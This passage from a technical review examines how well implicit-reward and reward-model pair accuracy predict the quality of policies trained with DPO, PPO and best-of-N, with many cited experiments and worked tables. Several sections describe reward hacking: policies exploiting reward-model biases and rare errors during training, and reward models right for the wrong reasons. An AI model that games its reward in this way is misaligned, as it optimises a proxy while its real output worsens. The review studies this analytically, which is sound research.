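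But offline policies had the higher implicit-reward accuracy. They reached 60–70% on the relabelled pairs, while online policies stayed around 50% or slightly below, which is no better than guessing. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the way the training data changes in online training. As soon as the policy gets slightly better at ordering its current answers, it starts generating different ones, so it never trains on a fixed set. The old pairs aren't used directly in its training, and any change in their probabilities is a side effect.

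None of the policies, online or offline, ordered pairs of their own answers significantly better than chance. If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, a perfectly trained policy would order all such pairs correctly. Implicit-reward accuracy can therefore be near 50% even when the text has clearly improved and the evaluator uses pairs newly written by the policy.

Tang and colleagues also considered whether online training works better because its labels come from a better classifier. The small preference model did order 70–90% of its training pairs correctly, whereas the offline policies peaked at about 70%. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports a similar gap, with implicit rewards often generalising worse to new data than separate reward models. It rejects the idea that this gap arises because judging an answer is easier than writing one.

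Tang and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy and win rate among the offline results. If poor classification were holding the offline policies back, the more accurate ones should have written better answers. They infer that improving accuracy, for instance with another loss or a larger model, is unlikely to improve the text much. Their data are too limited for such a broad conclusion, because the plots come from single runs with default settings and each accuracy is estimated from 256 pairs, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The offline accuracies differ by only about ten points, so this noise could hide a moderate correlation.

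Tang and colleagues warn against concluding from their pooled online and offline results that higher accuracy makes text worse. Online training isn't meant to classify a fixed dataset, so the choice of training method affects both accuracy and text quality. The correlation between them therefore doesn't show what would happen if a single policy became more accurate. The same caution applies to the negative correlation in the ECHO experiments, which also mixed different losses.

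The models were small even for 2024, and all prompts came from the training data. Online training also doesn't always outperform offline training. In *CroCo* (2026), which tunes models on their own answers across languages, offline DPO improved the model and the gain lasted, while online DPO with an outside reward model left it close to its starting level. *CroCo* attributes the online result to the policy exploiting the reward model's biases. Low accuracy on old pairs therefore doesn't indicate a good policy either.

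### Accuracy over the course of one run

Following a single policy through training avoids mixing methods. Chen and colleagues did this with Pythia-2.8B, again using DPO on HH-RLHF. At successive checkpoints they measured summed likelihood accuracy and the win rate over the reference model, with GPT-4 judging 500 answers per checkpoint. They plotted both measures against how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values.

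Early in training, accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model moved further from its starting point, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still going down, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

In a second experiment, they varied how much the reference model counts. Recall that $c$ is the reference model's error on a pair in nats and $m$ is the policy's log-probability difference in favour of the chosen answer. Their modified loss multiplies $c$ by a constant $\gamma$:

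$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m+\gamma c)\big)$$

With $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary DPO, and with $\gamma=0$ the reference model drops out of the loss. The weights below show the effect of $\gamma$ when $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model favours one answer in a pair by 10 nats. Each weight is the factor that multiplies a pair's contribution to the gradient at the start of training.

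| $\gamma$ | Weight on a pair the reference model gets wrong | Weight on a pair it gets right | Loss at which the wrong pair becomes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.127 |

A small $\gamma$ focuses training on correcting the reference model's errors, while a large one focuses it mostly on pairs that are already in the right order. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2. Across the models trained with values of 1.25 and above, accuracy and win rate rose and fell together. Over the whole range, they again rose together only among models whose weights had stayed close to the reference model.

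Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the margin too far damages the writing ability a model acquires in pretraining, but they did not test this. Their evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and a win rate based on 500 answers has a margin of error of about four points. They give no general threshold for "close", and distances between weights are hard to compare across models. The early correlation does not establish that the more accurate of two policies at the same stage writes better, because any two quantities that rise as training proceeds will be correlated.

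One might hope that DPO's loss would stop a policy from moving too far, since its derivation starts from a penalty on distance. Zhang and Ranganath construct a counterexample with three possible answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | DPO loss | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 69% |
| Policy 2 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 70% |

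Policy 1 has the lower loss, but it also has a slightly lower win rate and has moved further from the original model. Lowering the loss can therefore make both win rate and distance worse, so the loss is not simply a weighted sum of the two, even though such a sum would have the same ideal policy.

A larger study found a similar rise and fall. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each with six settings. They measured the average log-likelihood per token of the chosen and rejected answers in held-out pairs. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

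The runs with the largest likelihood gap between chosen and rejected answers did not produce the best text. In DPO and IPO runs with an excessive gap, win probability fell after about 1,000 training steps. Making the chosen answers more likely didn't reliably help either. For both model sizes, a curve with a single bend fit the relation between their likelihood and win probability better than a straight line did, with a typical error about a quarter smaller. This is indirect evidence about likelihood accuracy, because Shi and colleagues measured the size of the gap, not how often it had the right sign. It does show the pattern is not confined to one small model.

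They also propose two warning signs based on how the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The first is a fall in the entropy among the ten most likely tokens, especially after a rise. This entropy measures how evenly probability is spread among those tokens. The second is a fall in the combined probability of the most likely tokens, which makes the output more random and can lead a model to switch languages mid-text. Both signs accompanied declining performance in their experiments. A developer could track them alongside accuracy without paying for a judge.

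### Weak and strong preferences

Pair accuracy counts every preference pair equally, whether the chosen answer is slightly better or much better. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. Its method, DPO-PoP, asks annotators which of two preference pairs has the larger gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. These judgments are easier to make consistently than numerical ratings.

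Write $u_s$ for the implicit-reward margin of the pair with the stronger preference and $u_w$ for that of the weaker one. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma(u_s-u_w)$$

Training treats $u_w$ as a fixed target, so each update uses only the gradient from the stronger pair and aims to make that pair's margin larger than the weaker pair's. To keep training stable, the method limits the target to between 0 and 10 and computes it with a slowly updated copy of the policy.

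The two variants differ only in how they choose comparisons. In the iterative variant, every pair is the stronger one equally often, each time against weaker pairs. The random variant draws two pairs at random and trains on the stronger one. A pair at the 90th percentile of strength is therefore the stronger one in 90% of its comparisons, and a pair at the 10th percentile in only 10%, so the method trains on the first about nine times as often.

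In their main experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback and used the dataset's numerical scores to decide which preferences were stronger. They compared the two variants with plain DPO and three other versions of it, averaging the results over six runs. The first of these versions requires a fixed margin for every pair, the second takes the margin from the dataset's scores, and the third multiplies each pair's loss by the score difference. The table gives implicit-reward accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the win rate over plain DPO according to the reward model UltraRM, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

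| Method | Implicit-reward accuracy | Win rate over plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 50% (baseline) | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Margin from scores | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Loss weighted by scores | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The iterative variant is about nine points more accurate than the random one, but its answers scored worse on both evaluations, though both variants still beat plain DPO. The other rows may be stronger evidence, since five of the six methods have accuracies within one point of each other but win rates ranging from 50% to 62.4%. An evaluator who chose among these five by accuracy would have picked the one that weights the loss by scores, which did worst on AlpacaEval 2.

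Splitting the test pairs by strength of preference explains the difference between the two variants. The iterative variant gets more of the weak preferences right but more of the strong ones wrong. For example, a test set might contain 80 weak pairs, in which the chosen answer is better by 0.5 points, and 20 strong pairs, in which it is better by 4. A model that orders 68 weak and 12 strong pairs correctly has an accuracy of 80%, and one that orders 53 weak and 18 strong pairs correctly has an accuracy of 71%. If each mistake is weighted by the difference in quality between the two answers, the first model's mistakes total 38 points and the second's total 21.5. Weak preferences are also more likely to be noise, so a model that fits them closely may have learned little about what makes an answer good.

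The sizes of the implicit rewards fit this account. Differences in implicit reward had a correlation of 0.36 with differences in UltraFeedback's scores for the random variant, 0.29 for plain DPO, and 0.24 for the iterative variant. But this account of why the text differs remains a hypothesis. Chittepu and colleagues also prove a theorem for linear reward functions, in which the bound on the error rate grows with $\sqrt{\sum_i 1/m_i^2}$, where $m_i$ is the margin required for pair $i$. A margin of 0.1 adds 10,000 times as much to the sum as a margin of 10, so pairs with small margins loosen the bound most. However, the theorem assumes that the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, and the iterative variant did better on such pairs. The theorem also does not directly cover generated text.

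In further experiments from the same work, adding noise to the labels raised accuracy without improving the win rate. When the researchers corrupted the labels for comparisons of similar strength, the iterative variant's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3% as the noise increased, while its win rate stayed between 54% and 56%. When they flipped labels regardless of strength, its accuracy rose slightly and its win rate tended to fall. At the highest noise level, half the labels were flipped, so they carried no information about which preference was stronger. The model could still learn to order the pairs, because the loss always pushes chosen answers above rejected ones.

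A second pass over the training data had a similar effect on two of the other methods. With a fixed margin, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 68.7% and the win rate rose from 54.9% to 57.6%. With the loss weighted by scores, accuracy fell by two points and the win rate rose by almost six. With margins taken from the scores, however, both measures fell.

The trade-off between the two DPO-PoP variants nearly disappears with less data. When Chittepu and colleagues started from 7,500 pairs and drew twice as many comparisons, the iterative variant had an accuracy of 67% and a win rate of 68%, compared with 66% and 71% for the random variant. Both variants beat all the other methods on both measures, so here the methods with higher accuracy also wrote better text. But increasing the iterative variant's comparisons per pair from one to four lowered its accuracy from 67% to 65% and raised its win rate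 from 55% to 77%.

The main result held on Llama-3.1-8B, where the iterative variant had a higher accuracy than the random variant (82% against 71%) but a lower win rate (56% against 63%). UltraRM is an imperfect judge, since it was trained on UltraFeedback itself and agreed with GPT-4.1 mini on only 69% of 512 prompts. The two variants rank in the same order on AlpacaEval 2 for both models, but on the smaller model the iterative variant's lead over plain DPO is within the margin of error.

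### When accuracy does follow quality

These experiments suggest that rising pair accuracy usually goes along with better text within a single training run, while the policy is still close to the reference model. Accuracy is an unreliable guide for comparing training methods, because a method can improve either accuracy or the text without improving the other.

*AMaPO* (2025), which proposes another variant of DPO with adaptive margins, relies more heavily on likelihood accuracy. It uses this accuracy as its main tool for analysing training, because measuring win rates repeatedly takes a lot of resources. It cites Chen and colleagues for the claim that accuracy predicts performance within a certain range of KL divergence, but they measured distance between weights and did not establish such a range. *AMaPO* also treats the sign of the margin in most DPO-style losses as equivalent to the order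 of the likelihoods. This is not true of DPO itself, as the single-pair example in the background section shows.

*AgenticGen*, the system for advertising videos, likewise cites its gain in accuracy as evidence that its training works. Accuracy is more informative when a policy is compared with its own starting point, but a win rate or a live test would be better evidence of how good the advertisements are.

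*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), which trains models on ranked answers with a family of objectives called f-RPO, is the clearest published case of agreement between the two measures. All the ranking methods it tests improved the correlation between the model's order and the target order of given answers, and f-RPO's gains were the largest or among the largest. Two versions of f-RPO also had the best win rates over the untrained models on AlpacaEval, and one of them came first on three of the four models. In this case, the ranking measure helped identify the methods that led to better writing. The competing methods all train models to recover rankings, so their scores may be more comparable than those of an online and an offline policy.

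The choice of test pairs may matter as much as the choice of methods. Chittepu and colleagues also measured their six methods' accuracy on RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is better for a checkable reason. The random variant came first there, with 78.9%, and the iterative variant dropped to fourth, with 76.7%. From their published figures, one can calculate how well each set of pairs predicts the order of the win rates over plain DPO:

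| Rank correlation with win rate, six methods | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Six methods are too few for a firm conclusion, and both rows contain the same six. A plausible reason for the difference is that RewardBench has fewer near-ties and its pairs resemble the training data less, so a model gains little by fitting the quirks of one dataset. Still, RewardBench scores did not always distinguish the methods. When the researchers trained on 5,000 pairs, with GPT-4.1 mini judging which preferences were stronger, the five methods they compared all scored between 73.1% and 73.8% on RewardBench, although the random variant won 62.2% of its comparisons with plain DPO.

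## How well reward-model accuracy predicts the model trained on it

A separate reward model writes no text for users, so its accuracy matters only through its effect on a policy's answers. The direct test is to train a policy with the reward model and judge the result. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this is expensive and noisy, and that the result also depends on the algorithm, the policy's architecture and the computing power used. Many developers therefore choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. How well this works depends a lot on how they then use the reward model.

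### Picking an answer or training a policy

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the policy and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. This can make an answer at most N times as likely, because the answer must first appear among the N samples. With N = 16, an answer with a probability of one in a million reaches at most 16 in a million, and the KL divergence from the original policy is only about 1.8 nats.

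Reinforcement learning sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an answer can become. With PPO, an answer that the policy first gave one time in a million can become its usual answer. The reward model then has to score text that was almost absent from the data used to measure its accuracy.

### RewardBench 2 and the effect of lineage

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues tested both uses with *RewardBench 2*. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions people had asked chatbots. Most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from tests that developers also run on the finished policy, which can make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. In five of the six subject areas (factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The sixth covers questions with several right answers,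 such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a gap larger than the spread among the right ones. Reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and the best one reached 84.1%.

For best-of-N, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to every prompt from seven tests, including mathematics, programming and factual recall. Across the reward models, the average score of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not on preferences. Stronger models got too many of their 16 answers right, leaving the reward models little to choose between, so the correlation may be lower when such models generate the answers.

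Seventeen of the reward models were then used to train the same policy with PPO. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and DPO on similar preference data had raised that average to 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu-based, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
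| Tulu-based, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

In the first group, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made hardly any difference to the trained policy. In the published figures for these nine, benchmark score has a correlation of −0.26 with PPO result but 0.71 with best-of-16 result.

The last group had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, yet PPO barely improved the policy. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, but different organisations did the later training, so they belong to different lineages. The reward model with the top benchmark score, 72.6, came from the Llama lineage, and its policy scored 54.5. One of the reward models trained on flipped labels had a benchmark score of 22.1, worse than guessing, and its policy scored 54.2.

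Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy, and that its training prompts should resemble those used in PPO. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. The gap between lineages remained when they reduced the KL penalty, but only three of the reward models came from the other lineage. They also report the best checkpoint of each run, so their results don't show any later decline.

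### Simulated judges and human voters

An earlier experiment also found that accuracy predicted best-of-N better than PPO. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Each one took a turn as the "gold" judge, in place of real human preferences, while the other nine served as imperfect graders. For each of the 90 combinations they calculated

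$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised for the imperfect grader, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised for the gold judge itself. A value of 0.6 means that the imperfect grader delivered 60% of the possible improvement.

The grader's accuracy on RewardBench pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this value for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Graders with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. The correlation for PPO kept falling as Wen and colleagues replaced more of the benchmark's prompts with rewritten ones. In best-of-N on mathematics prompts, the result had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other subjects.

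Two changes to the test set did little to strengthen the correlation between reward-model accuracy and the policy's performance. Building the test pairs from the policy model's own answers did not consistently raise it. Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two raised it by 0.02 for best-of-N and 0.03 for PPO. With five answers, NDCG, a ranking measure used for search engines, predicted performance about as well as accuracy did.

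These reward models differed only in label noise, but developers choose between models that also differ in size, data and architecture. The gold judge and the graders started from the same model, so they may share errors that human judges would not make.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the bolder claim that the best policies come from reward models of moderate accuracy, not from the most accurate ones. The study used PPO to train small T5 language models to give long answers to factual questions, with reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The evidence is weak. All the reward models shared one architecture, and their accuracies covered a limited range, for example 64% to 77% for factuality. Three more reward models scored the policies, with accuracies of 70% to 78%, hardly better than the best of the models under test. Picking the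 best run from many combinations of reward model and training time also favours lucky runs, and these are likely to come from less accurate reward models simply because most models in the set are not the most accurate one.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to compare language models trained with different reward models. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each of nine popular reward models to build a set of preference pairs from these answers, with the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one, and trained a copy of Llama on each set with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in comparisons among the resulting models and three others that had not been trained this way.

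The best policy was rated 1216 and the worst 1172, so the best would win about 56% of votes against it. Llama was rated 1178 without the extra training. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest at 340 billion parameters, therefore brought no improvement.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with these ratings. The best predictor was accuracy on 16,038 pairs that Chatbot Arena visitors had voted on earlier, with a correlation of up to 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank 20 existing chatbots correctly barely predicted the ratings, even though the correct order came from the same votes. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy predicts better because it measures individual verdicts, while errors can average out in a ranking of whole chatbots.

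They also found that a reward model's scores in its weakest subject areas predicted the policy's performance better than its average score did, raising the correlation to 0.80. They attribute this to the policy's ability to exploit any weakness during training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) also suggests designing leaderboards to expose shortcomings instead of averaging scores.

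### Over-optimisation

Training changes which answers the reward model has to score, so a policy can exploit a weakness in the reward model. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the resulting over-optimisation by using a second reward model to stand in for the true judge. Wen and colleagues adopted the same set-up.

In the simplest account, the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, $r=r^*+z$, with both parts normally distributed. Write $\rho$ for the correlation between score and quality. Then

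$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

Here $\rho^2$ is the share of a high score that reflects real quality. The rest is luck, and selecting for high scores favors both. The table shows what this implies for best-of-16, with gains in standard deviations of true quality.

| Accuracy | Part of a high score that is real, $\rho^2$ | Gain in quality from best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.55 |
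| 75% | 50% | 1.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.68 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.77 |

Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy over-optimised to very different degrees. As selection became stricter, the true score hardly fell with one gold judge but fell for nearly all the reward models with another. So the errors can't all be independent noise. If they were, the more accurate reward model would always pick better answers, and choosing from more candidates would never hurt.

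An error confined to a rare kind of answer can do much more damage. Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of bad answer, which makes up one in 1,000 of the policy's answers. Only 0.2% of test pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the candidates include such an answer for 1.6% of prompts in best-of-16, and for 63% in best-of-1,000. With PPO, the policy can learn to write only these answers. That shift produces a KL divergence of ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats. With $\beta=0.05$, the setting in the *RewardBench 2* runs, the penalty is about 0.35 reward points, so overrating these answers by one point is enough to outweigh it.

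Some reward models fail much sooner. When Frick and colleagues let reward models choose among up to 32 solutions to programming tasks, many of them picked correct solutions less often as the number of candidates grew. One of the nine, InternLM2-7B-Reward, preferred the correct solution in only 44% of pairs on these tasks. The policy trained with it nevertheless got the third-highest rating from human voters, perhaps because few of their questions resembled these tasks. Frick and colleagues point out that DPO on a fixed set of answers also gives a policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors than PPO does.

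### Benchmarks that match the task

A benchmark should predict a policy's quality better if its questions resemble the ones the policy will answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built such a benchmark, CARB, with 8,576 prompts about the common knowledge, values, safety norms and idioms of ten cultures. As in *RewardBench 2*, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four.

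Researchers trained a Tulu 3 policy with each of 17 reward models, using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, and tested the policies on three sets of multilingual questions about culture. Scores on M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while scores on the CARB benchmark explained more than 60%. In best-of-16 sampling with 20 reward models, CARB scores again predicted the results well and M-RewardBench scores predicted them poorly.

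Both benchmarks measured accuracy on the same reward models, so the difference must come from the choice of test questions. However, GPT-4o helped write and check CARB and also graded the policies' answers on two of the three tests, so part of the agreement may reflect GPT-4o's preferences. The experiment also doesn't show whether CARB predicts performance beyond cultural questions.

Matching the benchmark to the task helped much less in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two competent answers to a personal question, only one of which meets that user's needs. The researchers used six reward models to improve a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and a larger Qwen model scored how well its answers met those needs. Accuracy on the benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results. The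 correlations for two other benchmarks were 0.14 or lower.

Ma and colleagues call their correlation strong and also report an NDCG of 0.93 for PPO. But with six models, about two thirds of the ideal score comes from first place, and the most accurate reward model happened to produce the best policy. The least accurate one, at about 54%, produced the second best. Without that reward model, the rank correlation for PPO would be 0.9.

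Some of the PPO runs, which had no KL penalty, made the policy much worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting policy scored between 0.12 and 0.15. After training with an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, it scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.02 on questions about society. The reward model was more accurate on the society questions, at 72% against 67% on the lifestyle questions. Over-optimisation may be the cause, but unstable training could produce the same scores.

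### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many newer reward models are generative. They write an assessment of both answers before giving a verdict, so a reader can check why they prefer one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, by using each to train a Qwen3-8B policy. Their accuracies were within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

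A reward model can pick the better answer for the wrong reason. In one illustration, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the better answer is the more sympathetic one. The reward model picks that answer because it has bullet points. The choice counts as correct, but a policy trained on such choices may learn to write bullet points instead of sympathetic answers.

To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each pair and check whether the reward model's reasons matched them. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the reasons failed this check for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Their fidelity score counts a pair only if both the verdict and the reasons are right. The first two rows below give their correlations with the trained policy's average test score, for seven reward models. The other two rows, calculated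 from their published scores, leave out RRM-32B.

| Correlation with policy quality | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | Human votes from Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, seven reward models | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity, seven reward models | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The finding that accuracy predicts little depends mostly on one collapsed run. That run still matters because developers want to foresee a collapse, and accuracy did not predict this one. With that run excluded, fidelity is still the better predictor, but by a smaller margin.

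Training experiments by Lai and colleagues further support this. When they trained Qwen3-14B as a reward model and rewarded only correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its fidelity fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. Policies trained with it averaged 59.4, barely above the earlier 59.1. When they rewarded only correct verdicts with matching reasons, accuracy reached 76.3%, fidelity 54.0% and the policy average 61.7.

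The fidelity score may partly measure how closely a reward model's reasoning resembles Gemini's, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the matches. There can also be several good reasons to prefer an answer. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that other strong models rarely fail the check.

### Why the correlations differ

Small samples explain much of the disagreement. A standard approximation gives these 95% intervals for four of the correlations between accuracy and results:

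| Experiment | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2*, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues, DPO and human votes | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues, PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The last three intervals overlap so much that the differences between the experiments may be noise. Even the 0.77 may be too high, because Frick and colleagues compared dozens of combinations of measure and subject area on only nine policies, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be an overestimate.

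The range of reward models matters just as much. Across all 17 PPO runs in *RewardBench 2*, benchmark score and PPO result correlate at 0.72. Without the three reward models trained on flipped labels, the correlation is −0.72, because the high-scoring models from the other lineage then dominate. Accuracy can therefore identify a broken reward model but still mislead a developer choosing among good ones. The nine reward models in the human-vote experiment all came from the upper part of the RewardBench leaderboard, which may be why RewardBench failed to predict their order. Similarly, the seven reward models in *R-Align* all scored between 72.9% and 76.3% on HelpSteer3, so their accuracies varied too little to be a good basis for prediction.

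Prompts and judges also differ between experiments. The human-vote experiment took its training prompts, its best test pairs and its voters from the same website, so they matched closely. A simulated judge is cheaper but can make the same errors as the reward model. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the judge agreed with people on 97.5% of the benchmark pairs, but one answer in each pair was written to ignore the user's needs. Agreement on such clear cases is weak evidence that the judge is reliable on the strange text a policy may produce after PPO without a KL penalty.

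Accuracy on prompts like those the policy will face is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing a reward model for best-of-N. Before a long PPO run, it is safer to use accuracy only to rule out bad candidates, then test the rest in short runs with an independent judge. Accuracy also does not measure how harmful each error is. Malik and colleagues, citing *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), note that it also does not measure how widely the reward model's scores vary across the policy's own answers.

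## Why some ranking errors matter more than others

Pair accuracy counts each misordered pair as one error, whichever answers are in it. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers with true qualities of 10, 3, 2 and 1. Scorer A swaps the top two and orders the rest correctly. Scorer B puts the best answer first but reverses the other three.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities, from highest score to lowest | 3, 10, 2, 1 | 10, 1, 2, 3 |
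| Pairs in the right order | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Quality of the answer selected from all four | 3 | 10 |
| Average quality when selecting from a random pair | 5.2 | 5.7 |

Scorer A makes one mistake, but it lowers quality by 7 points. Scorer B's three mistakes lower quality by 1, 1 and 2 points, and they have no effect if the best answer is among the candidates. NDCG, which gives more weight to the top of a list, is 0.81 for A and 0.97 for B if each answer's gain equals its quality.

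Training a policy makes the top of the ranking matter even more. The ideal RLHF policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta=0.1$ an answer that scores 0.9 gets 55 times the boost of one that scores 0.5. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from reward-model errors among high-scoring answers. With such errors, the win rate can look acceptable while the policy is close to its starting point, then collapse as the KL divergence from that point grows.

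### Slow learning from a perfect ranking

Even a perfect order doesn't guarantee that a policy will improve quickly. In the simplest model of reinforcement learning, the policy has one adjustable logit for each answer and there is no KL penalty. Each small training step then changes an answer's logit in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),\qquad \bar r=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]$$

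Here $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's own answers. An answer that scores above this average gets an upward push, which is stronger if the policy already produces that answer often. If all the scores are nearly equal, every push is close to zero.

The next table gives two sets of scores for the same four answers. The flat scores are in perfect order. The spread scores have scorer B's order, with the bottom three reversed.

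| Quality | Policy's probability | Flat scores | Spread scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Variance of the scores | | 0.0001 | 0.083 |

At the start of training, the average quality of the policy's answers rises about 21 times as fast with the spread scores as with the flat ones. A reward model can produce flat scores if it uses most of its range to separate sensible answers from nonsense that the policy never writes.

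*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a general version of this. It defines reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over answers sampled from the policy. Write $t_\gamma$ for the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\big)^{1/3}}$$

The variance is computed under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. The factor $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. If $c$ stays the same, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the reward model's own score and true quality, however accurate the reward model is. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it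 from growing quickly.

A second theorem compares two reward models for a policy with one logit per answer. The first orders every pair correctly but takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy. The second puts one good answer far above the rest and orders the others backwards. With 1,000 possible answers, it gets at most 999 of the 499,500 pairs right, or 0.2%, yet it improves the policy in a time roughly proportional to one over the good answer's initial probability. The theorem shows only that such reward models exist, not that accurate ones are usually slow. The full version shows that both fast and slow examples exist at almost any level of accuracy.

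Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model with perfect accuracy always selects the best available candidate. This may be one reason reward-model accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results in the previous section's experiments.

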